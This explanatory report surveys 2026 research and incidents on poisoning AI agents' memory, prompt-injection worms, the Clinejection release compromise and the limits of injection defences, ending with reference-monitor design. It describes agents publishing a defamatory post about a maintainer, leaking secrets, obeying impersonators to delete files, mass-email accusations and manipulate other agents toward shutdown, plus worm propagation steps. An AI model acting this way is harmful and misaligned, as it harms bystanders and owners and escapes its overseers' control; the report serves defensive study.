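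An earlier version of Leong's paper concluded nearly the opposite, that most leading models store such rules but rarely act on them. Because of a bug, the test program had saved only each rule's name, not its text. GPT-5.1 leaked in none of ten runs with the bug and in all ten after it was fixed. Leong reran the corrected tests on all 29 endpoints in October 2026. These tests are still limited because the tools were simulated, most endpoints had only ten runs, and the user's own request to save any rules made storage much easier than it would be for an attacker working alone.

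### The same model, very different results

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines a harder attack, in which a single email has to plant a false memory, keep the user from noticing and change the agent's behaviour in a later session. Each email arrived through a real mail server among harmless messages. The researchers trained a language model to write these emails by practising on a simulated agent, then tested it on 56 new cases.

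When the agent checked mail in the background, all three conditions held in 87.5% of cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and in 71.4% on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Hand-written attacks that simply asked the agent to silently save the memory never succeeded on either. On a weaker target, Grok 4.1 Fast, the plainest hand-written request worked in 78.6% of background cases.

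These numbers are hard to reconcile with Leong's. In Leong's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the attacker's address in one run of ten, and only inside a security warning. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the same model stored the false memory in 73.2% of background cases. The two setups differ in many ways, but the most likely reason for the gap is the attacker's text. Leong used a fixed memo, while Zhang and colleagues used emails that a model had learned to write through trial and error. If that is right, the fact that a model refuses one fixed text is weak evidence that it will refuse a better one.

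The gap between OpenClaw and Hermes also nearly disappears, with background success rates of 87.5% and 82.1% when both use GPT-5.4. Training had favoured emails that got the false memory into files the agent loads every time. This may explain why OpenClaw lost the advantage it had in MPBench, though the model was also different.

| Study | Models | How the text arrived | Reached memory |
|---|---|---|---|
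| Dash and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B | Labelled text or a tool | 34% (OpenClaw), 67% (Hermes) |
| Torres and colleagues | Four smaller or cheaper models | Email or calendar invitation | About 98% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-5 mini, Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Typed in the user's turn | 97–100% in the direct-write test |
| Leong | 29 commercial endpoints | Document the user asked the agent to search | From none to all runs, by model |
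| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, among others | Email through a real mail server | 96% and 73% |

An agent often saves an attacker's text to memory when its memory system saves everything or the user asks for the save. Otherwise, how often the agent saves it depends heavily on the attacker's skill.

Zhang and colleagues' rates for the last stage are probably too high for false memories in general. They started with 200 candidate memories, placed each directly in OpenClaw's memory, and kept only the 108 that changed GPT-5.4's behaviour. An attacker could do the same filtering before an attack, but not every false memory they might want to plant would pass.

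Secrecy was the easiest condition to break. When the user's request also asked the agent to report what it had checked and done, full success on OpenClaw fell from 75.0% to 1.8%, because the agent usually revealed the attack. It still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so the user would have to read the report and delete the entry. A background job, like the firm's Friday post, may have nobody reading its reports.

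### How long it lasts

None of these five studies included a delay of weeks. They ended one session and began another, which is a reasonable substitute because stored text doesn't change just because time passes. Its effect could still weaken if new entries crowd it out or a user notices something odd and objects.

Xu and colleagues tested both, and the planted preference still worked in every trial after more than 30 rounds of interaction and in at least 91.7% of trials when 100 harmless entries surrounded it. They also had the user warn the agent that risky tools might be unsafe and tell it to use the safe ones. In every trial, the agent went back to the risky tool on later tasks because the correction had left the stored entry in place.

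Blocking the memory may not be enough if the agent can find the original text again. Leong removed the tool that reads stored values back, which stopped the attack on eight of nine open-weight models run locally. But three models on Amazon's cloud service, from Mistral, Z.AI and OpenAI, searched the document collection again, found the fake memo and followed it, leaking in 39, 13 and 22 of 40 runs respectively. An owner who deletes a poisoned note should also look for the page, email or document it came from, or the agent may read that source and save the same note again.

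## What can go wrong when an agent publishes without review?

An agent can publish something harmful even if nobody has poisoned its memory. It may misjudge who can read a channel, attack a person who turned down its work, or pass on text that other agents then follow. When the software firm's agent leaked a contract, it also hurt the customer, who had never agreed to let an agent handle anything. People an agent writes about and people who install software it has worked on can also be harmed without having agreed to its involvement.

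### Secrets in the wrong channel

The six OpenClaw agents in the laboratory study by Shapira and colleagues had their own email accounts and used Discord, a group chat service. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

One agent, Ash, agreed to keep a fictional password secret for a researcher who was not its owner. It said it would "reply silently via email only", but it also mentioned the secret in a public Discord channel. Later, Ash's owner asked it to summarise the previous day and post about it. Ash published a long account on Moltbook that again revealed the secret's existence, though not the password. The owner's request was ordinary, and nobody was trying to make Ash disclose anything publicly.

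Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give an outsider the Social Security number in one of its owner's emails. When the outsider asked it to forward the whole email instead, it sent everything, including the Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details. Jarvis seems to have reacted to the wording of the request rather than the content of its reply. A program that searched outgoing messages for such numbers would have checked the reply itself, however the request was worded.

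Shapira and colleagues attribute some of these leaks to agents failing to keep track of who can see which channel. But a channel can also be less private than anyone thought. Moltbook launched in January 2026, and its founder said that AI had written all of its code. Wiz, a security company, reports in *Hacking Moltbook* that a key in the site's public code let anyone read and change the entire database, because nobody had set the rules that normally limit such a key. Wiz found 1.5 million access tokens for agent accounts, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. In some of those conversations, agents had sent each other working keys for OpenAI's services. An agent that kept a key out of its public posts could still have exposed it by sending it in a private message.

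Wiz reported the problem on 31 January, and Moltbook closed the last hole about three hours later. During the repairs, outsiders lost access to the private tables but could still edit posts. Wiz proved this by changing a live post. An attacker could have edited a popular post the same way and reached every agent that fetched it, without attracting readers first.

The database also listed about 17,000 human owners for 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register agents in bulk, and people could post as agents. Moltbook's registration figures, including the later count of 2.6 million, are therefore poor evidence of how many independent agents used the site.

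### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed it. The project requires every contribution to involve a person who understands the code, and the maintainers had reserved this task for beginners to learn on.

Shambaugh reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then went through his past contributions, searched the web for personal information and wrote a blog post of about 1,100 words, with some made-up details, accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. It published the post on its own blog and, according to Willison (2026), replied to the closed request with a link to it. The agent later apologised but left the post up.

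By an informal count, about a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog, so the post persuaded some readers. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with made-up quotations from Shambaugh. It admitted that an AI tool had fabricated them and withdrew the article. Shambaugh thinks the attack largely failed against him, partly because he understood what had written it and had time to publish a reply the same day. Many other targets would neither understand what had attacked them nor have time to reply so quickly.

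The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published their account. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, schedule its own reminders, and blog often about its work. The blog let the operator follow the agent's progress without getting messages from it, so they supervised it mainly by reading what it had already published. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it was published, and says they responded to the criticism only by telling the agent to be more professional. The agent kept running for another six days.

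The agent's personality file, SOUL.md, described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right. The file also banned leaking private information and being an "asshole", with everything else "fair game". It contained no tricks for getting around a model's safety training. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when two of the more combative lines had appeared. So even the operator couldn't tell whether a person or the agent had written the instructions that may have led to the attack.

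Shambaugh considered three explanations:

| Explanation | His odds | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without orders or approval | 75% | It worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack 8 hours in; the research and long posts came too fast for a person; their style differs from the operator's; the agent apologised and attacked nobody else |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could message the agent at any time, waited six days to come forward and released no private logs |
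| A person posed as an agent | 5% | No such attack had happened before; a Tsinghua University study estimated that people posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity |

The 59 hours of activity that Shambaugh reconstructed from GitHub records are good evidence that a program was running the account. They can't show whether the operator ordered the attack, since one short message would have been enough. The evidence on this question is mostly the operator's statements and a personality file the operator supplied, although the agent had posted a largely matching copy. The operator also has a reason to play down their part. Somebody launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story spreading, which suggests a possible profit motive, but Shambaugh suspects unrelated opportunists.

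He argues that it matters little to the victim whether the agent acted alone or its operator wanted the attack, because personal attacks have become easy to produce and hard to trace either way. The difference matters more for prevention, because a person reading the draft could have stopped an agent acting alone, but asking the operator for approval would not have prevented an attack the operator wanted.

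As a precaution, the operator ran the agent in a sandbox, a virtual machine closed off from the operator's own files, and had it use separate accounts. This protected the operator's data but not Shambaugh, because the agent attacked him through the blog and GitHub account it was supposed to use. The setup also appears to comply with Meta's Rule of Two, since the agent read strangers' text and published but had no access to private data. But that rule addresses prompt injection, and Shambaugh's refusal was an ordinary comment with no hidden instruction.

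### Outsiders who use the agent's voice

An outsider can also get someone else's agent to do the damage, most simply by pretending to be its owner. Anyone can change their display name on Discord, but their user ID stays the same. When a researcher took the name of Ash's owner in a channel where the two had already been talking, Ash noticed that the ID didn't match and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier mismatch, and Ash accepted the researcher as its owner. On the researcher's orders, it deleted its memory and configuration files, changed its own name and handed over administrative access.

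After the two-week study, Shapira and colleagues used the same trick to test defamation. A researcher posing as the owner told Ash that a named man was trying to harm the owner and all Jews. The researcher told Ash to warn all its contacts and get other agents to write about the man on Moltbook. Within minutes, Ash had emailed its full mailing list. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook but couldn't, because its account was temporarily suspended for an unrelated reason.

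A third researcher took control more gradually by persuading Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher could still edit the document. The researcher then added "holidays" with special rules. On one of them, Ash was supposed to manipulate other agents into shutting down. After a reminder to check the date, Ash tried to do this to another agent by email. The researcher also added a list of banned members, and Ash removed them from the server when asked to enforce the list.

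Checking what Ash saved would not have revealed this attack, because Ash saved a link to a document that was harmless at the time. Later edits to the document changed what Ash did without changing its memory. An owner who allows such a link therefore needs to treat the document as untrusted every time the agent opens it.

The agents also resisted several attacks. One refused to forge the sender of an email, and another refused to alter stored mail even though it could reach the files. Two agents rejected a stranger's claim that someone had stolen their owner's accounts, but they checked the claim by asking the Discord account that the thief would have controlled. One agent warned another about a researcher's suspicious requests, and the two agreed on a stricter policy.

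These cases show what can happen, but not how often. Shapira and colleagues say their goal was "not to statistically estimate failure rates", and they did not record every failed attempt. Several researchers had tried and failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded through a private channel.

### From one agent to the next

In another failed attack, a researcher tried to get an agent to post a fake system announcement on a simulated Moltbook. An encoded passage contained instructions for any agent that read it to send its identifiers to an outside address and spread a false warning about lost data. The agent decoded the passage, identified it as an attempt to steal data and refused to publish it. It also refused when the instructions came in an image or behind fake administrator tags.

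Ash, by contrast, shared the link to the constitution with Jarvis without being told to. The announcement had many signs of an attack, such as hidden text and false authority, while the constitution looked like a set of club rules. Agents that block obvious attacks may still spread something that looks like normal cooperation.

A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, and text can do something similar among agents. An earlier attack called Morris II spread through simplified email assistants. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, tested the idea on unmodified OpenClaw in an isolated network. Their worm spreads in three stages:

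1. A message in a shared channel persuades an agent to copy the attacker's text into AGENTS.md, its file of operating instructions.
2. The program loads that file in every new session, and the agent carries out the attacker's command.
3. The text also tells the agent to pass it on when it posts in a shared channel, where other agents read it.

Over 2,250 trials with five models, 63% of attacks succeeded. The rate was 82% when the text arrived in a skill the agent installed from a public marketplace. These rates probably overstate the danger of a single forum post, because the attacking agent could send further persuasive messages if its target didn't comply at first.

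The worm travelled through as many as five agents in a row. Chains mostly died out because each model reworded the text slightly, eventually removing the part that made it spread. A worm that spreads through a web link avoids this because every new agent fetches the same page.

OpenClaw's built-in sandbox stopped the worm completely, but Zhang, Wei and colleagues found almost no use of effective controls in the public configurations they examined. A sandbox also stops only the actions that its boundary blocks. The sandbox in the MJ Rathbun case enclosed the whole agent but still let it edit its own files and post.

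A worm can spread between agents that run different software. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, report three-step chains across different agent frameworks, with no human action after the first message. They don't name the frameworks because the developers are still working on fixes. They found 31 kinds of stored file or record that could bring an attacker's text back to the model, 26 through the user's turn and 5 through the system prompt.

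According to Zha and Wang, models followed planted text more often when it was in the user's turn than in the system prompt, because they treat the user's turn as a direct command and the system prompt as background. This is hard to reconcile with Das and colleagues' point that developers train models to trust the system prompt most. Zha and Wang describe compliance only as "high" or "lower", without giving rates, so their result can't resolve the conflict.

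### How much hostile text agents meet

Estimates of the share of hostile posts on Moltbook depend heavily on what counts as hostile. In *When Agents Talk*, the security company 10a Labs (2026) used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from the site's first seventeen days and labelled 18.28% of them harmful. Most of those contained manipulative rhetoric, such as flattery or appeals to fear, and 10a Labs warns that its classifier may flag such rhetoric too often. Only 1.48% of all posts were explicitly malicious, such as attempts to steal passwords or get agents to run dangerous commands. A security expert reviewed these posts by hand, so 1.48% is the more reliable figure for technical attacks.

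*Behind the Prompt* (2026) puts adversarial content at 12.8% of 370,737 posts, a third of which were duplicates. Another study, cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), found language urging readers to act in 18.4% of posts, but such language can be harmless. The narrow count of technical attacks, by contrast, can miss attacks that work by persuasion. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) classified 31.9% of the attacks they found as social engineering and only 3.7% as prompt injection. They also found that adversarial posts got six times as much engagement as normal ones.

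Even at the lowest rate, an agent that reads 50 random posts has about a 53% chance of seeing at least one malicious post. Real feeds aren't random, and one spam campaign peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute, so some agents will see far more hostile posts than others. These studies counted posts, and their figures don't show how many agents obeyed the malicious ones.

### When a post keeps spreading

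Whether a planted text spreads depends on how many new carriers each carrier creates. A carrier here is an agent that has stored the text and posts it. Suppose that 50 agents read each post, 10% of them store the text, and 25% of those repost it. These numbers are made up for illustration. Each carrier then creates

$$R = 50 \times 0.10 \times 0.25 = 1.25$$

new carriers on average. Because $R$ is above 1, each round tends to be larger than the last. Starting from one carrier, the tenth round would add about nine. If only half as many agents repost the text, $R$ falls to about 0.63 and the spread dies out after reaching fewer than three carriers on average, including the first.

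A defence can therefore stop an outbreak even if it is too unreliable to protect any one agent. In this example, blocking just over 20% of reposts would bring $R$ below 1. A filter that catches half of them would end the spread, though it would protect an individual owner poorly. Halving the number of readers or the share that store the text would work equally well, because $R$ is the product of the three numbers.

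If each reader acts independently, a text with $R = 1.25$ that starts from a single post still has about a 62% chance of dying out. An attacker can reduce that chance to below 1% by starting with ten posts.

The calculation assumes that each carrier posts the text once, to agents that haven't seen it before, but an agent on a timer may post it many times. Three posts to three fresh groups of 50 would raise $R$ to 3.75, and halving reposts would then leave it at about 1.9, still high enough for the text to spread. But rewording makes the text less effective as it travels, and new readers eventually run out.

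### The Cline release

An agent can also contribute to a harmful release even when publishing isn't part of its job. Cline is an AI coding tool that developers install through npm, a public registry of software packages. Its maintainers used a bot built on Claude Code to sort issues filed on GitHub. According to Willison, anyone could trigger the bot by opening an issue. The issue's title went into the model's prompt, and the model could run shell commands.

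The security researcher Adnan Khan found that an attacker could use this bot as a first step towards taking over Cline's releases. According to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, he reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and got no response. He made it public on 9 February. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes an attack chain that combined prompt injection, a poisoned cache in GitHub's build system and badly separated credentials.

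On 17 February, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) confirms the attacker used a stolen publishing token and added a script that installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. Snyk concludes the attacker exploited the flaw Khan had described. Khan, quoted in the AI Incident Database, says he ran his tests only on a copy of the project. The attacker had apparently found his test before he published his findings, so the theft may have begun before 9 February.

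The altered version was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, but fewer machines may have been affected because downloads can include repeated and automated installations. Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

The bot's job was to sort issues, so a list of its tools would not have included publishing software. An attacker who compromised it could still publish a release. Cline says the release contained no malicious code, since OpenClaw is a legitimate program. But the attacker chose what the script installed and could have used the same release to install malware.

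## Why can the model not be relied on to guard itself?

The attack on Cline seems to have worked because a bot's model treated an issue's title as an instruction. If the model had ignored it, the attack would have ended there. Developers have therefore tried to make models ignore such text, or to have another model catch it first. These defences now stop most known attacks, but each depends on a model correctly classifying text that the attacker chooses.

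### What the defences try to separate

In injection-resistance training, developers train the agent's own model on examples of attacks so that it learns to continue the user's task when a document or tool result contains instructions to do something else.

Marking changes the context without changing the model. Spotlighting uses special delimiters to separate trusted from untrusted text and tells the model which part to attend to. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Both give the model more text to interpret, and Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style can outweigh the markers around it.

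An input classifier is usually a small model trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. It reads incoming text before the agent does and blocks whatever resembles an attack.

Other defences, such as PromptArmor, use a full language model as the inspector. Data Sentinel tells a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the key, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the outside text, not the user.

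All of these separations are statistical. A classifier gives each text $x$ a score $s(x)$ and blocks the text if the score is above a threshold $t$. It can make two kinds of error:

$$\text{missed attacks} = P(s(x) \le t \mid x \text{ hostile}), \qquad \text{false alarms} = P(s(x) > t \mid x \text{ harmless})$$

Lowering the threshold $t$ catches more attacks but blocks more harmless text. A detector can avoid both errors only if it scores every hostile text higher than every harmless one, which is impossible when the same sentence can be hostile in one context and harmless in another. One attack that got past a detector looked like an office policy on rescheduled meetings and used words that a real policy could use, but following it deleted a file.

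Similarly, training a model to resist attacks makes the unwanted response less likely on texts like the training examples, but nothing in the program rules that response out.

### The Attacker Moves Second

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences. Ten were against prompt injection, and two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker.

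Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. They had usually tested each defence on a fixed list of known attacks, or with a general attack program not adapted to it. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence. They generated candidate texts, ran them against the defended system, scored the results and used the scores to write better candidates. In the search version, a language model rewrote the most successful texts over many rounds. In the reinforcement-learning version, the scores also trained the attacking model. In a separate competition, more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

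| Defence | Method | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marking | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeating the request | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% |
| StruQ | Training | Every case tested |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Input filters | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Input filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret key | Every case tested |
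| MELON | Second run | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Against the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, the success rate had been as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% for MetaSecAlign.

The successful attacks exploited whatever distinction the defence relied on. Prompt Sandwiching emphasises the user's task, so an attack presented the harmful step as necessary for that task. Attacks on StruQ imitated system messages. MELON compares two runs, so its attacker added a condition that made the model behave harmlessly in the second. Combining several filters didn't solve the problem either. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants, taken together, broke every case.

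These rates are for a strong attacker with plenty of computing power. The search attack on the filters could see each filter's confidence score. Someone who plants a web page and waits gets no such feedback, though they could practise on their own copy of an open-source agent. The attacks also had different goals, and making a model print a set phrase, the test for StruQ, achieves much less than making an agent send private data. Nasr and colleagues therefore warn against using the figures to rank the defences. More broadly, they argue that tests can show that a defence is broken but not that it is secure.

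### How well current models resist

Models have improved a great deal since then. On a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan in late 2025, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. (If the attempts had been independent, a hundred would have succeeded more than 99% of the time, so some cases must have been much harder to break than others.)

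Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports far lower rates on a newer Gray Swan benchmark. Gray Swan ran public competitions in which people wrote injections against leading models, and selected 1,804 that worked on several of them. It then replayed these attacks against new models in 37 scenarios that involve writing code, calling tools or operating a graphical interface. Each attack aims to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment.

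| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best competing model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. The rate also varied by setting. For Fable 5.1, it was 4.1% after 15 attempts when the agent operated a graphical interface, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's extra protections against injection, so the finished products may do better. Other safety filters were on, and in about half of the coding runs they passed the request to an older model, which resisted about as well.

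But the 1.0% measures Fable 5.1's resistance to attacks that people developed against other models. Models do worse against attacks tailored to them, so Anthropic made the comparison fairer by leaving out the models that the competitors had targeted.

Changing the set of attacks can also change the rate for the same model. Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% when Anthropic first reported it, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and 4.8% in the September system card. The September results included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, which probably explains most of the increase, although Anthropic had also changed how its safety filters handled requests during the test.

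Adaptive tests are better evidence. According to the marketing firm Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic reported in June that adaptive attacks on Fable 5 in coding had a 0.41% success rate, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. But coding is one of the easier settings to defend. VentureBeat reported in February that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 had a success rate of 0% in coding but 78.6% in a graphical interface after 200 attempts, or 57.1% with additional safeguards.

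Results from other developers are harder to compare. OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, so nearly 3% of the indirect ones got through (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). A single score doesn't show how much an attacker gains by trying again. In the spring, VentureBeat found that OpenAI had tested GPT-5.5 only on known attacks through connectors to outside services, and that Google had published no injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models.

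Independent testers can still break the newest models. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor (which shares its name with the detector), tests models on long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. It reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses, but a successful attack still shows that a model is vulnerable.

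None of this measures the slow attack on the software firm very well. A model could score highly on Gray Swan's benchmark and still save a plausible remark as a note on blog style. Saving the note causes no irreversible harm that day, and detectors tested on memory poisoning missed most attacks of that kind.

### A low rate is not a guarantee

The Decoder also reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. Suppose that each scenario is an independent draw from some larger pool of attacks, and that the true success rate in that pool is $p$. The chance of seeing no successes is

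$$(1-p)^{129}$$

This chance stays above 5% until $p$ reaches about 2.3%, so the result is compatible with a true rate of about one in 43, even if real attackers choose at random from the same pool.

Real attackers don't choose at random. A benchmark estimates the average chance of success over a set of attacks $D$, while an attacker looks for the single text that works best among all possible texts $X$:

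$$\text{benchmark: } \operatorname*{average}_{x \in D} P(\text{success} \mid x) \qquad\qquad \text{attacker: } \max_{x \in X} P(\text{success} \mid x)$$

The average success rate across attacks can be close to zero even when the most effective attack succeeds almost every time. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test commissioned by Anthropic in which no attack on a Claude Code safety feature succeeded. Rehberger's targeted attack later worked roughly 60–80% of the time on a small sample.

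A rule enforced in code can hold regardless of what the model reads. If the software firm's program gives the Friday session no mailbox tool and no other route to the mail, nothing in the stored notes can make that session read the mailbox, however cleverly an attacker words them. The owner therefore doesn't need to test the rule against a sample of notes.

The guarantee fails, and the contract can still leak, if the program does not work as intended, if a shell command or second tool can reach the same mail, or if an earlier session copied contract terms into the notes. The owner can check for these problems before the agent runs, but nobody can check every text that a stranger might write.

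### What rules miss and models can catch

Fixed rules also fail, often because somebody specified them badly, as when Salesforce's list of approved domains still included an expired one.

Rules that check each action separately can also miss a harmful sequence. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital agent that speeds up several discharges with no attacker involved. Each discharge is justified and passes its check, but together they break the required observation period. Developers can use a language model to turn written policies into formal rules, but the rules may be incomplete or misstate the policy.

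Some harm doesn't involve a forbidden action at all. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, describe an agent that reviews scientific papers. A submission says that leading experts consider it the best work in its field, and the agent gives it a higher score. The agent has called only the tools it was supposed to call. Qu and colleagues say that a secure agent should satisfy

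$$J(q,\, d \oplus \delta) = J(q,\, d)$$

where $J$ is the agent's decision, $q$ the user's request and $d$ the material it has to read. The added text $\delta$ is anything that doesn't change the correct answer, such as the paper's praise for itself. The rule-based systems they reviewed don't enforce this condition. Those systems control which tools the agent calls and what data it passes to them, and they generally assume that the tools themselves are honest.

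A good model can do better than a rule here because it can take context into account. It can recognise that self-praise is not evidence, or that deleting a file has nothing to do with its task of moving a meeting. An agent in the study by Shapira and colleagues refused to post a fake system announcement for this reason, while someone writing a rule to block the post would have had to anticipate the trick.

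### Resistance as one layer

Several layers of model judgement are better than one, but how much better depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Anthropic checks incoming tool results for injections in many of its products, and Claude Code's default mode adds a classifier that can block dangerous actions. Anthropic says an attack would have to defeat both independently. If each check missed 5% of attacks, 0.25% would get past both if their errors were unrelated, but 5% would if the same attacks fooled both. Checking text and actions separately should produce fewer shared mistakes than running two filters on the same text, but an attacker can still look for text that leads to an ordinary-looking action.

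The same calculation applies when one of the layers is a set of rules in code. Suppose that a model follows 1% of injected instructions and that the rules fail to cover 5% of the harmful actions an attacker might want. If attackers picked their goals at random, 0.05% of attacks would succeed. But an attacker who knows the rules will pick only goals they don't cover, so the model's own resistance would be the only protection left and 1% of attacks would succeed.

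For the software firm, rules can keep the customer's data out of the Friday post, but they can't stop the attacker's note from making the post false or embarrassing. To prevent that, the owner would have to rely on the model's judgement or read the post herself.

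## What should a layer between the agent and the outside world guarantee?

A rule enforced in code can hold no matter what the model reads, but only if the agent can't bypass or rewrite the code. A mediation layer is software outside the model that checks the agent's reads, memory operations and actions and can refuse them. In the 1970s and 1980s, computer scientists worked out what such software should guarantee on machines whose users didn't all trust one another. Much of that work also applies to agents, but a language model mixes everything it reads, so it's harder to tell which input caused which action.

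### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Any of them could write programs, so any of them could write a hostile one. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what its user may do. The mechanism that does this has to meet three requirements:

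1. Every access goes through it.
2. Nobody can tamper with it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson's example of failure was GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended this check while most of the operating system was running, even when that code was carrying out a user's request. Treating the operating system as the monitor didn't help, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse. Testers had also broken into it several times.

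The layer should guarantee that the agent can't bypass it. Suppose a software firm puts a checker in front of its agent's email tool. If the agent also has a shell, it can send the same data to a web server with a short command, and the checker never runs. A list of forbidden commands won't fix this, because the agent can write and run a new script. The firm has to cut off the shell's network access or route all of its traffic through the layer. The layer should also hold the access tokens, so that any request that bypasses it fails for lack of credentials. Every way of writing to memory needs to be covered too, since a check on OpenClaw's memory process doesn't stop a file tool from editing MEMORY.md directly.

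An agent that can edit its own files can also edit any rule stored in them. The agent Ash, for example, deleted its own configuration files when an impostor told it to. Even if a line in AGENTS.md against publishing customer data stays intact, the model may not follow it. The layer's code, rules, labels and logs must therefore be stored where the agent has no write permission, and the agent must not be able to restart the layer with different settings.

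The size requirement means that a language model can't make the final decision, because nobody can test its response to every possible text. The layer can still use a model as an additional check, provided that the model can add refusals but not overrule them.

Anderson also warned that when hired testers fail to break into a system, its security remains unknown. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues made the same point about injection defences more than fifty years later.

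A reference monitor enforces a list of permitted accesses, but someone has to write the list. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson describes the mechanism as a way to contain running programs, and says a secure system also needs a model of who may do what.

### Small permissions

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out several design principles. One is least privilege, which Wagner's *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* sums up as working with "the minimal set of powers needed to get the job done". The firm's Friday job needs to read some facts about finished projects and add one post to one blog, so it doesn't need a shell or a mailbox.

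A capability is a convenient way to grant such a small power. Saltzer and Schroeder define it as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use the object it names. The layer could give the Friday session a ticket that lets it add one post to the firm's blog but not edit old posts or write to another site. Capabilities would also have protected the billing file that Hardy's compiler overwrote, because the user who named the file had no ticket for it.

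But a ticket to publish doesn't limit what the agent publishes. Denning (1976) pointed out in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* that most access controls cover immediate access to an object but not where the information goes next. The firm's agent was allowed to read the mailbox and write to the blog, and those two permissions were enough to make the leak possible.

### Labels for secrecy and trust

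Information-flow control means enforcing rules on where data may go by attaching labels to it and carrying them through every step. One of Denning's examples is a system with medical, financial and criminal records. Medical data may go only to places cleared for medical data. A document that combines medical and financial data may go only to places cleared for both. In general, if a program computes a value from inputs $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and sends it to a destination $b$, the rule is

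$$L(a_1) \oplus \dots \oplus L(a_n) \to L(b)$$

Here $L$ gives the label of an item, $\oplus$ combines labels, and the arrow means "may flow to". In the records example, a label is a set of categories, $\oplus$ is set union, and data may flow to any destination whose set includes all of the data's categories. A public blog's label is the empty set, so no medical or financial data may go there. Such labels form a lattice, meaning that any two have a single least restrictive label that covers both.

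Data can also leak without anyone copying it. Suppose the agent posts a thank-you note whenever a customer renews a contract. Readers can then tell who renewed and, from a missing note, who left. Denning calls this an implicit flow. Her rules cover it, but they don't cover covert channels, such as a program that signals a secret by slowing the computer down.

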